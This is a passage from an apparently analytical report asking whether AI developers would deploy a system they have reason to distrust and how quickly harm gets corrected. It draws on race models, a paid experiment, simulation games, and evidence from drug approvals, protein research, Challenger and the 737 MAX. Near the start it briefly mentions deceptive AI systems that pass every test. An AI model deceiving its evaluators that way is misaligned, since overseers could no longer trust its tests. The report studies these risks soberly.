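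The first row also shows an exception, since public information is less dangerous there than private information. When everyone can see that the leader is far ahead, the leader can be careful and still win. Adding teams can also lower the risk instead of raising it. If each team knows only its own capability, *e* is 0.5 and µ is 6, going from two teams to five cuts the risk from about 2.1% to 0.5%. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and a weak team is unlikely to beat four others.

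Every team in the model cares about avoiding disaster, which is as bad for the winner as for everyone else, and knows exactly how dangerous its choices are. The model therefore supports the version of the deployment premise in which people release a system they have good reason to distrust. It doesn't include deceptive systems that pass every test. It also provides no evidence about the correction premise, because it ends when the first system succeeds or fails.

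### A race with many rounds

Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, modelled a longer race in which developers can respond to one another. Two developers need to complete *W* rounds of work, each choosing in every round whether to work safely or unsafely. Safe work costs *c* and proceeds at speed 1. Unsafe work avoids that cost and proceeds at a higher speed *s* (here *s* means speed, not safety). In each round, the developers share a market benefit *b* in proportion to their speeds, and whoever finishes first takes a large prize *B*.

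Somebody may expose a developer's unsafe work, in which case the developer earns nothing that round. The developer may also suffer a setback that wipes out everything it has earned. The probability of this setback is *p* for a developer that always works unsafely and *p*/2 for one that works unsafely half the time.

Han and colleagues modeled a population of 100 such developers, who meet in pairs and tend to copy whoever earns more. Some always choose Safe, some always choose Unsafe, and others start with Safe and then copy their rival's previous move.

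The prize's influence depends heavily on the length of the race. In the main example, the prize is 10,000 and the market benefit is 4 per round. Over 100 rounds, the prize is worth 100 per round and far outweighs everything else, but over a million rounds it is worth only 0.01 per round and hardly affects anyone's choice.

In a short race, the earnings along the way are small enough to ignore, so the incentives are easy to calculate. The next table shows them for *s* = 1.5, in units of what each developer earns per round when both are Safe.

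| Risk of a setback, *p* | Safe against Safe | Safe against Unsafe | Unsafe against Safe | Unsafe against Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1 | 0 | 2.4 | 1.2 |
| 60% | 1 | 0 | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| 90% | 1 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.15 |

At a 20% risk, Unsafe has the higher payoff whatever the rival does, and two Unsafe developers do better than two Safe ones. At 60%, Unsafe still has the higher payoff against either kind of rival, but both developers would do better if both were Safe, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma. At 90%, Safe is the better choice against a Safe rival, and the population mostly settles on Safe.

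Two values of *p* separate these three outcomes. Two Unsafe developers earn *s*(1 − *p*) each, which is less than 1 when *p* exceeds 1 − 1/*s*. A developer that meets Safe and Unsafe rivals equally often does better by being safe when *p* exceeds 1 − 1/(3*s*). With *s* at 1.5, these thresholds are 33% and 78%. When *p* is between them, the developers would all prefer a safe race but learn to run an unsafe one.

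In a very long race, finishing first matters less than the earnings from each round. Unsafe development is then rare unless the risk of a setback and the chance of exposure are both fairly low. Han and colleagues also find conditions in which developers are more cautious than is best for them as a group, so regulation in favour of safety would make them worse off.

That conclusion doesn't carry over to catastrophic risk. The model averages earnings per round, so the same prize counts for more if it arrives sooner. Two Unsafe developers, who finish 1.5 times as fast, therefore do better than two Safe ones whenever the risk of losing everything is below 33%. The paper also measures social welfare as the developers' average payoff. A variant spreads the setback among everyone in the race, which leaves the thresholds for a short race unchanged, but people outside the race still have no payoffs.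 If a setback could kill or disempower them, safe development would be collectively better at a far lower risk.

Adding developers to a short race widens the range in which Unsafe wins even though everyone would prefer Safe. One Unsafe developer is enough to beat a group of Safe ones, which is close to Carlsmith's point about the number of actors. The pattern of competition also matters. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) models the same race on networks. When every developer had the same number of rivals, the network made almost no difference. When a few developers had very many rivals and most had only a few, unsafe development became much less common. The paper suggests that regulators could influence a whole industry by concentrating on a few well-connected firms.

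### Later models with different results

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, modeled states racing to adopt a military technology that could cause a disaster for all of them. Races in their model are usually more dangerous when a small lead greatly improves the chance of victory. Armstrong and his co-authors found ignorance safest, but in this model more openness between rivals could make a race safer or more dangerous. A state that learns about a rival's capabilities can discover that the two are far apart, in which case they compete less, or that they are close, which gives both a reason to compete harder.

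Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) found in *Safety Not Guaranteed* that when rivalry is only moderate, or the state that is behind is not very capable, that state doesn't use the risky technology unless it catches up with the leader. This contradicts the common expectation that the competitor that is behind will be the reckless one. They contrast this result with the case of highly adversarial states. The level of hostility between rivals therefore affects who takes risks as well as how many risks they take.

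Economists have since applied similar reasoning to companies. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety as they work towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human abilities. In this model, splitting a fixed pool of resources among more firms shifts more of it into speed, which raises the risk of doom if AGI arrives. Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but whether this raises or lowers that risk depends on whether the market is above or below a critical size.

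Above the critical size, firms race even though they expect to lose by reaching AGI. This may be the most useful result for the deployment premise, because it means a firm's decision to continue doesn't prove that its managers expect a good outcome. They may continue because they expect to be worse off if they alone slow down.

### Assumptions and missing measurements

All these models assume some trade-off between safety and speed or performance. Given that assumption and a large enough reward for winning, competition often reduces safety, as one would expect. The assumption is reasonable but not always true, because careful developers may reach the market first if customers refuse unreliable products or regulators block them. The models are more informative about questions that common sense can't settle, such as what effect more information would have, and these are the questions they disagree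 on.

The outcome depends on quantities nobody has measured, including how much time a developer saves by skipping a particular precaution, how much of the reward goes to whoever is first, and how bad a company's managers would consider a rival's success. Companies could probably work out the time saved from their own records. The probability that a skipped precaution leads to catastrophe is much harder to estimate, because nobody has seen it happen. Han and colleagues say they turned to theory because data on the AI race were hard to obtain.

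These gaps greatly affect the results. With two teams, *e* = 1 and no information about capabilities, the formula from *Racing to the Precipice* gives a 75% chance of disaster if skill matters half as much as cutting corners (µ = 0.5), 50% if they matter equally (µ = 1), and zero if skill matters twice as much (µ = 2).

### An experiment with 338 participants

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) turned a version of the repeated race into a game for paid online participants. They recruited 471 people, of whom 340 finished, and their main regressions cover 2,888 decisions by 338 people. Each participant ran a company competing with one other. A Safe move advanced the company by 1 step and an Unsafe move by 1.5. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20% chance of being the last.

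Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize. Participants also earned between 0.6 and 2.4 units per round, and Unsafe moves always paid more. Winners, but not losers, risked a setback that would cost them all their earnings from the race. The probability of a setback was a maximum risk multiplied by the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe. With a maximum of 60%, for example, a winner who had chosen Unsafe half the time faced a 30% risk.

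Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered two hypotheses before collecting data. They expected participants to choose Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and they expected participants' choices among a set of gambles to predict how they behaved in the race. The data supported neither hypothesis. Participants chose Unsafe 56% of the time at both risk levels, and their choices among the gambles did not predict their moves in the race.

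The researchers added a version with a 10% maximum risk after seeing that participants did not behave as their original model predicted. The Unsafe share in that version was 64%. (One figure caption in the paper gives the difference in the opposite direction, which conflicts with the paper's own averages.) The comparison with the 60%-risk group is imperfect because the groups played at different times and South Africans made up 69% of the 10%-risk group but only 23% of the 60%-risk group. The difference in Unsafe share was no longer statistically significant in regressions that adjusted for nationality and other characteristics.

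The rules of the game may explain why a higher maximum risk deterred so few people. Against a rival who always plays Safe, a single Unsafe move is enough to win the whole prize. Even in the version that looked most dangerous, a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 90%, that one move carries only a 10% risk of a setback. It would earn the player about 99 units on average, compared with 59 for staying safe throughout. In real projects, a single unsafe step may or may not carry so little risk, depending on whether the skipped test would have found a serious problem.

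#### What predicted Unsafe moves

After finding no support for their hypotheses, Fernández Domingos and Han explored the data for other patterns. The clearest was that participants were more likely to choose Unsafe if their opponent had just done so. In one full regression, the coefficient for this effect was 0.64 (*p* = 0.001) for a player who had just chosen Safe and whose lead or deficit was average for the sample. For such a player, an opponent's Unsafe move would be associated with a rise in the chance of choosing Unsafe from, say, 50% to about 65%.

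The size of this effect is uncertain. In the preregistered type of regression, which allows for lasting differences between pairs of players, the coefficient was only 0.28 (*p* = 0.057). The order of moves can also be misleading, because if one player always chooses Unsafe and the other follows, each player's Unsafe moves will tend to come after the other's, although only one is responding. The researchers describe the coefficients as associations and warn against treating them as causal effects. Still, the result is what one would expect if people cut corners partly because their rivals do.

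The claim in the paper's title, that falling behind drives unsafe development, has weaker support. In the simplest regression that includes race position, players who were ahead were slightly more likely to choose Unsafe (coefficient 0.106, not significant at the 5% level). The fuller regressions let the effect of position depend on what both players had just done. Adding up their coefficients gives the effect of being one step further ahead in each situation. A negative number means that players who were behind chose Unsafe more often, which would support the title's claim.

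| Previous moves | Without first-round choice | With first-round choice |
|---|---|---|
| Both Safe | −0.24 | −0.30 |
| Own Safe, opponent's Unsafe | −0.04 | −0.08 |
| Own Unsafe, opponent's Safe | +0.21 | +0.17 |
| Both Unsafe | +0.25 | +0.21 |

The two columns differ in whether the regression also accounts for the player's first-round choice. Only the top row clearly fits the title, and its figure is statistically significant in the second column (*p* = 0.048) but not in the first (*p* = 0.113). After a player's own Unsafe move, the sign reverses, and players who were ahead were more likely to choose Unsafe again. This reversal is statistically significant in both columns. Such situations were common, since 58% of all moves were Unsafe. A more accurate summary than the title is that players respond to their opponents and that the effect of falling behind depends on the circumstances, much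 as in the model by Stafford and colleagues.

Fernández Domingos and Han also built an evolutionary model with four strategies that reproduces the general pattern of results across the three risk levels. But they chose the strategies after seeing how participants behaved, so the fit shows that the explanation is coherent and does not independently test it.

The experiment had no version in which people worked alone or shared the prize regardless of who came first, so it can't show how many of the Unsafe moves were due to the race. Only the player who took a risk could be harmed by it. Participants also knew the exact odds, whereas a company's managers would have to interpret ambiguous test results and warnings from their staff.

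Earlier experiments on contests are better evidence that competition itself can increase risk-taking. As Fernández Domingos and Han summarise them, people take more risks when doing so improves their relative performance, when they are unlikely to win otherwise and when the winner takes most of the reward. The effects also depend on factors such as gender, rank and record in previous contests. But few of those experiments involved repeated races in which each risky move speeds up progress and adds to the danger.

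### Simulation games

Role-playing exercises put people in situations closer to the ones that worry Carlsmith. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) reviews 43 games of *Intelligence Rising* played between September 2020 and July 2024. Two teams represent the American and Chinese governments, and two represent technology companies. Each turn covers two years, in which the teams choose policies and divide their research effort, sometimes in secret. A facilitator decides what happens next, often using dice. A game usually takes four to five hours, according to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI — through a board game*.

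Most games had 8 to 12 players, many of whom knew the subject well. The groups included four from AI companies, two from insurers and seven from think tanks or other non-profits, as well as students and trainees. Five larger games took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, whose members are often concerned about AI risk. In at least 39 of the 43 games, some players worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so.

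The facilitators saw several recurring patterns. Players running companies stressed the importance of safety to governments but often gave it low priority in their own research until near the end. Governments usually reacted to problems late. Agreements to slow down were rare, and at least one party usually tried to cheat. No team delayed deploying the most advanced AI because of imminent safety concerns, although the facilitator explicitly offered that choice in almost all the games.

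In almost every game, however, at least one team became an advocate for safety. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that pausing development before the most advanced stage often prevented a catastrophe. In quite a few games, the side that was behind attacked to stop the leader from deploying its system. These attacks were a kind of forcible intervention, but the attackers mainly feared domination by a rival, so the attacks are poor evidence about whether governments would act together against a misaligned system.

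None of the 43 games included a delay, but they are nothing like independent trials of how real developers behave, so they can't be used to infer that developers delay less than about 7% of the time. The designers wanted to teach people about AI risk, and they built the game so that companies would race ahead unless governments acted early. The victory conditions also encourage a final push for advanced AI. A player who releases a dangerous system harms no one, whereas a chief executive would have to consider employees, customers, lawyers and the possibility of dying in the disaster.

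The same three people helped design the game, ran the sessions, judged the players' actions and wrote up the results. They had completed record forms for only 17 games, and they describe most patterns with phrases such as "quite a few games" instead of counts. Players who already worry about AI might act out the disasters they have read about, or they might be more careful than real executives, so the direction of the bias is unclear. Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge many of these problems. Axios nevertheless reported that the project "validates growing alarm" about reckless adoption, but a teaching exercise can't do that. The games are better for discovering ways a race might go wrong, such as a last-minute theft of research secrets that upsets an agreement.

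### From a possible mechanism to a frequency

The models show how sensible people could come to release a dangerous system, as the deployment premise requires. Developers who understand a risk and dislike it may still accept it if they expect a rival to go ahead. The models also show whether certain changes would raise or lower the risk under stated conditions. The experiments make it more believable that real people respond to competition this way, at least when a few pounds are at stake.

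None of this work provides a base rate for how often developers would deploy misaligned AI despite warnings. In the models, the frequency of unsafe releases depends on unmeasured quantities, and in the experiment and the games it depends on rules the researchers wrote.

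## Launch decisions under competition and deadlines in other industries

Field studies examine people whose careers, profits or customers depend on what they do, under rules that no researcher wrote. Economists and political scientists have studied scientists, drug regulators, airlines, software companies and garages in this way. Most of these studies measure the quality of the finished work, not how often somebody launched a product after a warning. They therefore test whether people take less care when they are in a hurry or afraid of losing to a rival, which is only one part of the deployment premise.

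### Races to publish protein structures

Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, studied structural biologists, who work out the 3D shapes of proteins. A team typically grows crystals of a protein, records how they scatter X-rays, and fits a model to the results. Teams often work on the same protein without knowing it, and the first to publish gets most of the credit. According to Kellogg Insight (2025), second-place projects are nearly 20% less likely to appear in a top journal, and their papers receive 21% fewer citations. Losing teams are at a real disadvantage, but a much smaller one than in the race models, where the winner usually gets nearly everything.

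Scientists deposit their structures in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank, which scores each one on objective measures such as how detailed the X-ray data are. Hill and Stein combined these scores into a quality index. To estimate how promising each project looked beforehand, they predicted the structure's citations from facts already available, such as the organism the protein came from and how many papers already discussed it. They then compared structures at the 90th percentile of predicted citations with structures at the 10th.

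Promising structures were more likely to end in a race. Hill and Stein define a race as a case where a second team had already deposited the same protein when the first team's structure came out. About 6% of the less promising structures were in races, and the share was 3.8 percentage points higher for promising ones. Promising structures were also finished sooner and were lower in quality. The table shows how these two differences change under stricter comparisons. The second and third rows apply the published regression coefficients to the same gap in predicted citations.

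| Comparison | Time saved | Loss of quality (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| Promising against less promising structures | 2.5 months | 0.7 |
| Same, allowing for the size of the protein | 2.3 months | 0.6 |
| Same, within one lead scientist's projects | 1.5 months (not significant) | 0.5 |
| Same, relative to groups with little interest in priority | over 4 months | 0.4 |

The quality gap could arise partly because promising proteins are harder to study. Large proteins usually are harder, but allowing for size reduces the gap by only about a tenth. The third row shows that the gap remains when Hill and Stein compare projects run by the same person, so it is unlikely to arise just because careless scientists are drawn to glamorous projects.

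The last row, from an earlier draft, Hill and Stein (2024), is the most informative. It uses publicly funded "structural genomics" groups, whose job is to cover as many kinds of protein as possible. These groups publish papers on only about 20% of their structures, while other laboratories publish on more than 80%, so they have much less reason to race. If difficulty alone explained the lower quality of work on promising proteins, quality should fall equally in both kinds of laboratory as the proteins become more promising. It fell in both, but more steeply in the ordinary laboratories, and the two did equally good work on the least promising proteins. The researchers consider 0.4 a conservative estimate because the genomics groups may also care a little about being first.

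Human proteins provide another check. They attract more races than other proteins and are slightly less complex on average, yet their structures are about 0.2 standard deviations worse. The published article adds a survey experiment across several fields that randomly varied how competitive a project seemed to scientists. They worked faster and did fewer quality checks when they believed the competition was intense. A survey is weaker evidence than a record of actual work, but random assignment rules out other differences between projects as the explanation.

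The measure of time starts when a team collects its X-ray data, so it omits the months or years spent growing crystals. Poor quality in this field also doesn't put lives at immediate risk, though it does have practical consequences. Designing a drug around a protein generally requires a resolution of 2.5 ångströms or better, and about 35% of the ordinary laboratories' structures fall short of that.

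Other scientists eventually produced better structures of the same proteins, closing about three-quarters of the quality gap, although the best version took an average of 4.1 years to appear. Improving a structure usually means repeating the whole experiment. Hill and Stein estimate that this work has cost between $2.3 billion and $6.6 billion since 1971, at $120,000 per structure. Scientists could repair the damage because a poor structure in a database does no further harm while another team redoes it.

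Structural biologists once avoided these races through an informal agreement among a few laboratories that knew one another. A team that announced it had crystallised a protein could usually expect others to leave that protein alone. The custom broke down as more people entered the field and fewer unsolved proteins remained, and structural biologists are now secretive about their projects. The custom's failure as the field grew fits Carlsmith's concern about the number of AI developers.

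### Drug approvals just before a deadline

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether companies may sell new drugs. It has no competitors, but it has had review deadlines since 1992. Under the Prescription Drug User Fee Act, drug companies pay fees that help fund the agency's staff, and in return the agency has to finish nine out of ten reviews on time. The limit was six months for priority drugs and twelve months, later ten, for the rest. Missing these targets could cost the agency tens of millions of dollars.

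*Drug Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) compared drugs that the FDA approved in the last two months before a deadline with drugs it approved at other times. The odds of a later withdrawal for safety reasons were 5.5 times as high for the drugs approved just before a deadline, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.3 to 27.8. The interval is wide because withdrawals are rare, and it is compatible with anything from a modest effect to a very large one.

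Three FDA officials, Nardinelli, Lanthier and Temple, challenged the result in the same journal later that year. Carpenter returned to the question with different colleagues and a longer run of data in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012), which first examined when the FDA approved drugs. Approvals bunched just before the deadlines, and the bunching moved when the deadlines did, from around the twelfth month to around the tenth for standard drugs. No such pattern existed before 1992. The bunching is hard to explain except as a response to the deadlines.

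They then analysed what happened to 337 drugs after approval. For drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline, the odds of a safety withdrawal were 6.92 times as high as for other drugs, and the odds of a new "black-box" warning, the most serious kind on a US drug label, were 3.27 times as high. Safety alerts were also more common. The difference in probability is somewhat smaller than the odds ratio. If 3% of other drugs were withdrawn, for instance, an odds ratio of 6.92 would mean that about 18% of the drugs approved near a deadline were withdrawn, which is about six times the rate.

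The regressions controlled for the disease, the year, the company's experience, the number of similar drugs and whether the drug had priority status, but they could not control for everything a reviewer knew. If doubtful applications tend to use all the available time, drugs approved near the deadline would be riskier even if nobody rushed. Carpenter and colleagues suspect the harm arises late in the process, when reviewers settle the wording of labels and plans for managing known risks. A hurried reviewer might then approve a good drug with inadequate warnings.

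*Evaluation of Pre-marketing Factors to Predict Post-marketing Boxed Warnings and Safety Withdrawals* (Schick, Miller and colleagues, 2017) used the FDA's internal data and reached the opposite conclusion. Its five authors included two of the officials who had challenged the 2008 article. They studied 219 drugs submitted from November 1997 and on the market before the end of 2009, and found no link between the timing of approval and later withdrawals or boxed warnings. Drugs with priority review were more likely to receive a new boxed warning (3.51 times, as the authors put it), as were drugs that already had one at approval (3.88 times). The authors concluded that reviewers may be unable to foresee these problems from the data they have, in which case more time would not help much.

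But only 11 of the 219 drugs were withdrawn, so reclassifying two or three of them could change the result considerably. The sample also leaves out drugs submitted in the first years of the deadlines, which Carpenter's sample includes. The researchers worked for the agency whose decisions they were studying, though it also had the best records.

Evidence on a broader category of safety problems gives some support to Carpenter's side. Pharmacy Times' *Drug Safety Concerns Often Noted After Receiving FDA Approval* describes a 2017 study by Downing and colleagues of new drugs that the FDA approved between 2001 and 2010. Safety problems were significantly more frequent among drugs approved near a deadline but significantly less frequent among drugs reviewed in under 200 days, so quick approval does not in itself predict safety problems. Reviewers probably finish easy cases early and reach the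 deadline with the difficult ones, which makes it hard to separate the effect of hurrying from the effect of difficulty.

There is strong evidence that deadlines changed when drugs were approved, but only suggestive evidence that they made drugs more dangerous. A reader who trusts the FDA's data more than Carpenter's could reasonably doubt that they did.

### Holidays and the end of the year

Regulators can rush decisions even without an official deadline. Cohen, Gurun and Li (2020) collected thousands of drug approvals from the United States, Europe, Japan, China and South Korea for *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*. Regulators granted 18.6% of them in December, more than twice the average for other months. They also approved more drugs in the last ten days of a month. American approvals rose in the week before Thanksgiving, and approvals in the Asian countries rose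 before the Lunar New Year, but neither increase occurred elsewhere.

These regulators had no quota to meet by the end of the calendar year. The FDA's fiscal year ends in September, and its review deadlines depend on when each application arrives. Cohen and colleagues therefore attribute the surges to people finishing pending work before a natural break.

Drugs approved in December had about 20% more reports of harmful side effects than comparable drugs approved at other times, in both the United States and Europe. The American figure is significant only at the 10% level in the stricter of the two regressions. The difference for drugs approved at the end of a month was similar in the United States but smaller in Europe. December drugs also had more reports in years with bigger rushes, about 10% more per drug when December's share of the year's approvals was nine percentage points higher.

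The researchers tested two other explanations and found support for neither. One was that regulators save their hardest cases for December, but the drugs approved that month were no more novel than others, either in their chemistry or in what they targeted in the body. The other was that companies time dubious applications so that they come up for a decision during the rush. Drugs approved in December did have more reports of side effects than other drugs, but drugs whose official deadlines fell in December did not.

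Reports of side effects are a rough measure of safety, because widely used drugs attract more of them. The American results persist when the researchers adjust for how widely each drug is used, but they could not make that adjustment for Europe. Their estimate that rushed reviews caused between 1,400 and 9,000 deaths a year relies on much stronger assumptions, including that the drugs caused the additional deaths reported. They also note that if regulators are normally too cautious, some haste could do more good than harm by getting useful drugs to patients sooner.

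Busy regulators could clear their workload as quickly by rejecting drugs as by approving them. Cohen and colleagues suggest that they approve more because approvals are visible, and politicians and the press treat them as a sign of productivity. Rejection also brings immediate complaints from companies and patients, while the harm from a bad approval may take years to appear and will be hard to trace to a rushed decision.

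### When competition and liability make products safer

Competition can also push companies to be more careful. Arora, Forman and colleagues (2010), in *Competition and Patching of Security Vulnerabilities*, studied security flaws that appear in several companies' software at once, usually because the companies use the same code. Companies released a fix sooner when more of their rivals had the same flaw, and also when companies in entirely different markets had it. Once one company publishes a fix, attackers can learn about the flaw, and customers can see which companies have not fixed it. The study measures repair after release, so it gives more reason to hope that companies would correct misaligned AI than that they would avoid deploying it.

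The threat of lawsuits can have a similar effect, depending on who has to pay. In *First Do No Harm?*, Currie and MacLeod (2008) compared American births before and after states changed their malpractice laws. Complications became more common where states capped damages for pain and suffering, and less common where states stopped patients from collecting the whole sum from whichever defendant had the most money. The second change tied doctors' liability more closely to their own share of the blame.

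Airlines are a good test of whether companies in financial trouble skimp on safety, since maintenance is expensive and passengers can't inspect it. *Safety and Profits in the Airline Industry* (Golbe 1986) found no significant relationship between profits and accidents. *Profitability and Product Quality* (Rose 1990), which used data on 35 large American carriers from 1957 to 1986, found that less profitable airlines had more accidents, but mainly among the smaller carriers. Accident rates in the United States kept falling after Congress let airlines compete on fares and routes in 1978.

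Accidents are so rare that a study could easily miss a real effect. Still, if financial pressure regularly led big airlines to take serious risks, these data should show it more clearly. An airline can't cut maintenance below the minimum that inspectors set. Crashes are also public, and pilots risk their own lives.

Vehicle emissions testing shows the opposite pattern. In parts of the United States, private garages carry out the legally required tests, and drivers choose which garage to use. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce et al., 2013) analysed 28 million tests at more than 11,000 garages. Garages with more competitors nearby passed vehicles more often, and were more likely to lose a customer whose car they failed. Drivers want to pass and other people breathe most of the pollution, so garages competed for customers by making the tests too lenient.

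The garages and the software companies were both trying to please customers, but drivers benefit from lenient inspections, while software customers suffer from security flaws. The level of competition in an industry is therefore not enough to predict whether its companies will be careful.

### Challenger

Unlike these studies, accident investigations show how managers respond when they hear a serious warning and have to decide what to do. The investigation into the space shuttle *Challenger* accident is among the most detailed. A presidential commission chaired by William Rogers published its findings in June 1986, less than five months after the accident.

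The shuttle's two booster rockets were built in segments, and rubber O-rings sealed the joints between them. Engineers at NASA and at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, had known for years that hot gas sometimes damaged the rings. The damage from the January 1985 launch, the coldest up to then, was especially worrying. That July, the Thiokol engineer Roger Boisjoly warned his managers in a memo that a failed joint could kill people. The flights continued while the company worked on a better design.

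On the evening of 27 January 1986, the forecast for the next morning's launch was far colder than for any earlier launch. Thiokol's engineers told NASA in a teleconference that cold would stiffen the O-rings, and the company recommended against launching below 53°F, the lowest temperature it had experience with. NASA's booster managers objected strongly, and one of them, Lawrence Mulloy, asked whether Thiokol wanted them to wait until April. Thiokol's managers asked for a break to talk privately, and during it a senior executive told the head of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. The company then withdrew its objection, although its engineers had not changed their minds.

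*Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off the next morning, killing all seven people aboard. The commission found that Thiokol's management had reversed its position to accommodate a major customer. It also found that the senior NASA officials who gave final approval did not know Thiokol had first advised against the launch.

So the people who understood the danger could not stop the launch, and those at the top who could have had not heard about it. The managers between them were under pressure to keep to an ambitious schedule and had seen damaged rings come back from several successful flights. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan argued that each safe return made the damage look more acceptable, until by 1986 managers regarded it as a known and tolerable risk. She called this the normalisation of deviance. On her account, the launch did not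 require anyone to knowingly gamble with the crew's lives.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Competition influenced the 737 MAX more directly. In 2010 Airbus announced a version of its A320 with more efficient engines, and in 2011 American Airlines, a loyal Boeing customer, agreed to buy large numbers of the new planes. Boeing had been considering a new aircraft, but within weeks it committed instead to putting new engines on the existing 737, which would be faster and cheaper.

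The new engines were larger and sat further forward, which changed how the plane handled in some conditions. Boeing added software called MCAS, which could push the nose down without pilot input. MCAS took its reading of the plane's angle from a single sensor, although the plane had two. Boeing wanted airlines to be able to move pilots to the MAX without expensive simulator training. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if regulators required such training, so it had a strong reason to present MCAS as a minor change.

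The US House transportation committee published an investigation in September 2020 that lists several internal warnings at Boeing. In a simulator session in 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when the MCAS software activated wrongly, and judged the result catastrophic. Boeing assumed in its safety analysis that pilots would respond in about four seconds. In 2015 an engineer asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. Boeing later made MCAS more powerful, but key officials at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certified the plane in March 2017, did not fully understand the change. Most pilots didn't know that MCAS existed.

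In October 2018, a faulty sensor reading activated MCAS on a Lion Air flight, and the plane crashed, killing 189 people. Boeing and the FAA told pilots how to respond to the problem but let the MAX keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. An internal FAA analysis that December estimated that, without a fix, there could be about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. In March 2019, the same system contributed to an Ethiopian Airlines crash that killed 157 people. China grounded the MAX the next day, Europe followed, and the United States grounded it three days after the crash. The FAA let it fly again in November 2020, after 20 months.

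At Boeing, different people knew about different parts of the problem over about five years, and there was no single meeting like the one before *Challenger*. Most of them probably saw their part as one issue among many in a large engineering project. The decision after the first crash is harder to excuse, because by then the FAA had a written estimate that more people would die unless Boeing fixed the system, and the agency bet that the fix would arrive in time.

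The grounding also shows that regulators can act very quickly once they accept that a product is dangerous, although in this case they accepted it only after a second crash. They could locate every plane and order it to stay on the ground.

### Selection on the outcome

These two cases are famous because people died. Few people outside Thiokol would have heard about the teleconference if *Challenger* had returned safely, or if NASA had accepted the company's first recommendation and waited for a warmer day. Hardly anyone remembers that NASA, under the same schedule, had called off the previous day's attempt because of a stuck hatch fitting and high winds.

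An invented example shows how much this can distort an estimate. Suppose companies plan 1,000 launches and engineers raise serious warnings about 100 of them. Managers call off 80 and go ahead with 20. Two of those 20 launches end in disaster, as does one of the 900 that nobody warned about. Anyone who studies only the three disasters will find that managers overrode a warning in two of them, or 67%, even though managers overrode only 20% of all warnings.

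Now suppose that managers were reckless and went ahead with 80 of the 100. At the same accident rate, eight of those launches would end in disaster, and eight of the nine disasters, or 89%, would have followed an overridden warning. These managers ignored warnings four times as often as those in the first case, but 67% and 89% are not very different, so an investigator who looked only at disasters couldn't tell which kind of managers an industry has.

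The missing cases include the example's 18 launches that went ahead despite a warning and turned out well. These matter for the deployment premise, which is about what people decide, whatever the outcome. Investigators also read old memos knowing what happened later. Boisjoly's warning stands out now, but managers at the time received many others, some of which must have been about problems that never materialised.

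NASA's managers made the same sort of mistake with their own data on the night before the launch. They looked at the earlier flights with damaged O-rings and saw damage at both low and high temperatures, which suggested that temperature did not matter. They left out the flights with no damage. The Rogers Commission put them back in:

| Temperature of the joints | Flights | Flights with O-ring damage |
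|---|---|---|
| 63°F or below | 4 | 4 |
| 66°F or above | 20 | 3 |

If temperature had made no difference, the chance of finding damage on all four of the coldest flights would have been about 1 in 300. The evidence that cold mattered came from comparing the damaged flights with the undamaged ones.

The protein study largely avoids this problem because the archive contains both good and bad structures. The drug studies avoid only part of it, because they include approved drugs that never caused trouble but not applications that the FDA turned down, for which the agency does not consistently publish data. Cohen and colleagues cite figures suggesting that the FDA approves about 60% of new drug applications and that about 90% of drugs entering human trials never reach the market. Many launches are therefore halted, but many of those drugs failed because they did not work, rather than because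 they were dangerous. These launches were also halted in an industry where companies need permission before they can sell a drug.

### Conditions that predict corner-cutting

Timing seems to matter most when the reward for finishing is immediate and the harm is delayed. A regulator gets credit for an approval this year, while the drug's side effects may appear long after people have forgotten who reviewed it. The reward need not be large. Structural biologists cut corners even though finishing second would still have earned them most of the citations, and regulators hurried to finish pending work before a holiday.

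Corner-cutting is also more likely when the customer doesn't mind. Poor safety harms airline passengers and software users, who can switch to another company if they find out about it. Drivers who want their cars to pass inspection don't object when the inspector cuts corners. Laws that make careless people pay for the harm they cause can partly replace pressure from customers, as the malpractice study suggests, but only if a court can trace the harm to someone.

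When the evidence is unclear, the decision to launch depends largely on who has the burden of proof. Drug companies, including the vaccine makers in the pandemic, have to wait. On the night before the *Challenger* launch, Thiokol's engineers had to prove that the shuttle would fail. They could not do so with the data they had, so the uncertainty favoured launching. Boeing's engineers had raised questions about MCAS without proving that it would cause a crash, and the project continued.

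The organisation's structure can then keep a warning from the people with the power to act on it. At NASA the warning stopped at the middle managers responsible for the schedule, and at Boeing much of it never reached the regulator. No study has measured all these conditions together across many industries, so their relative importance is a matter of judgment. The NASA and Boeing cases are particularly weak evidence of that importance, because warnings may have reached decision-makers at many similar organisations, who then cancelled the launch.

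## How long harmful products and technologies have taken to be withdrawn or restricted

The correction premise depends on whether and how quickly people act on a warning. Regulators grounded the 737 MAX within days of its second crash, but few harmful products are as easy to find and stop as an airliner. The best data on this delay are for medicines, because doctors publish reports of suspected side effects and regulators publish withdrawals.

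### Withdrawn medicines

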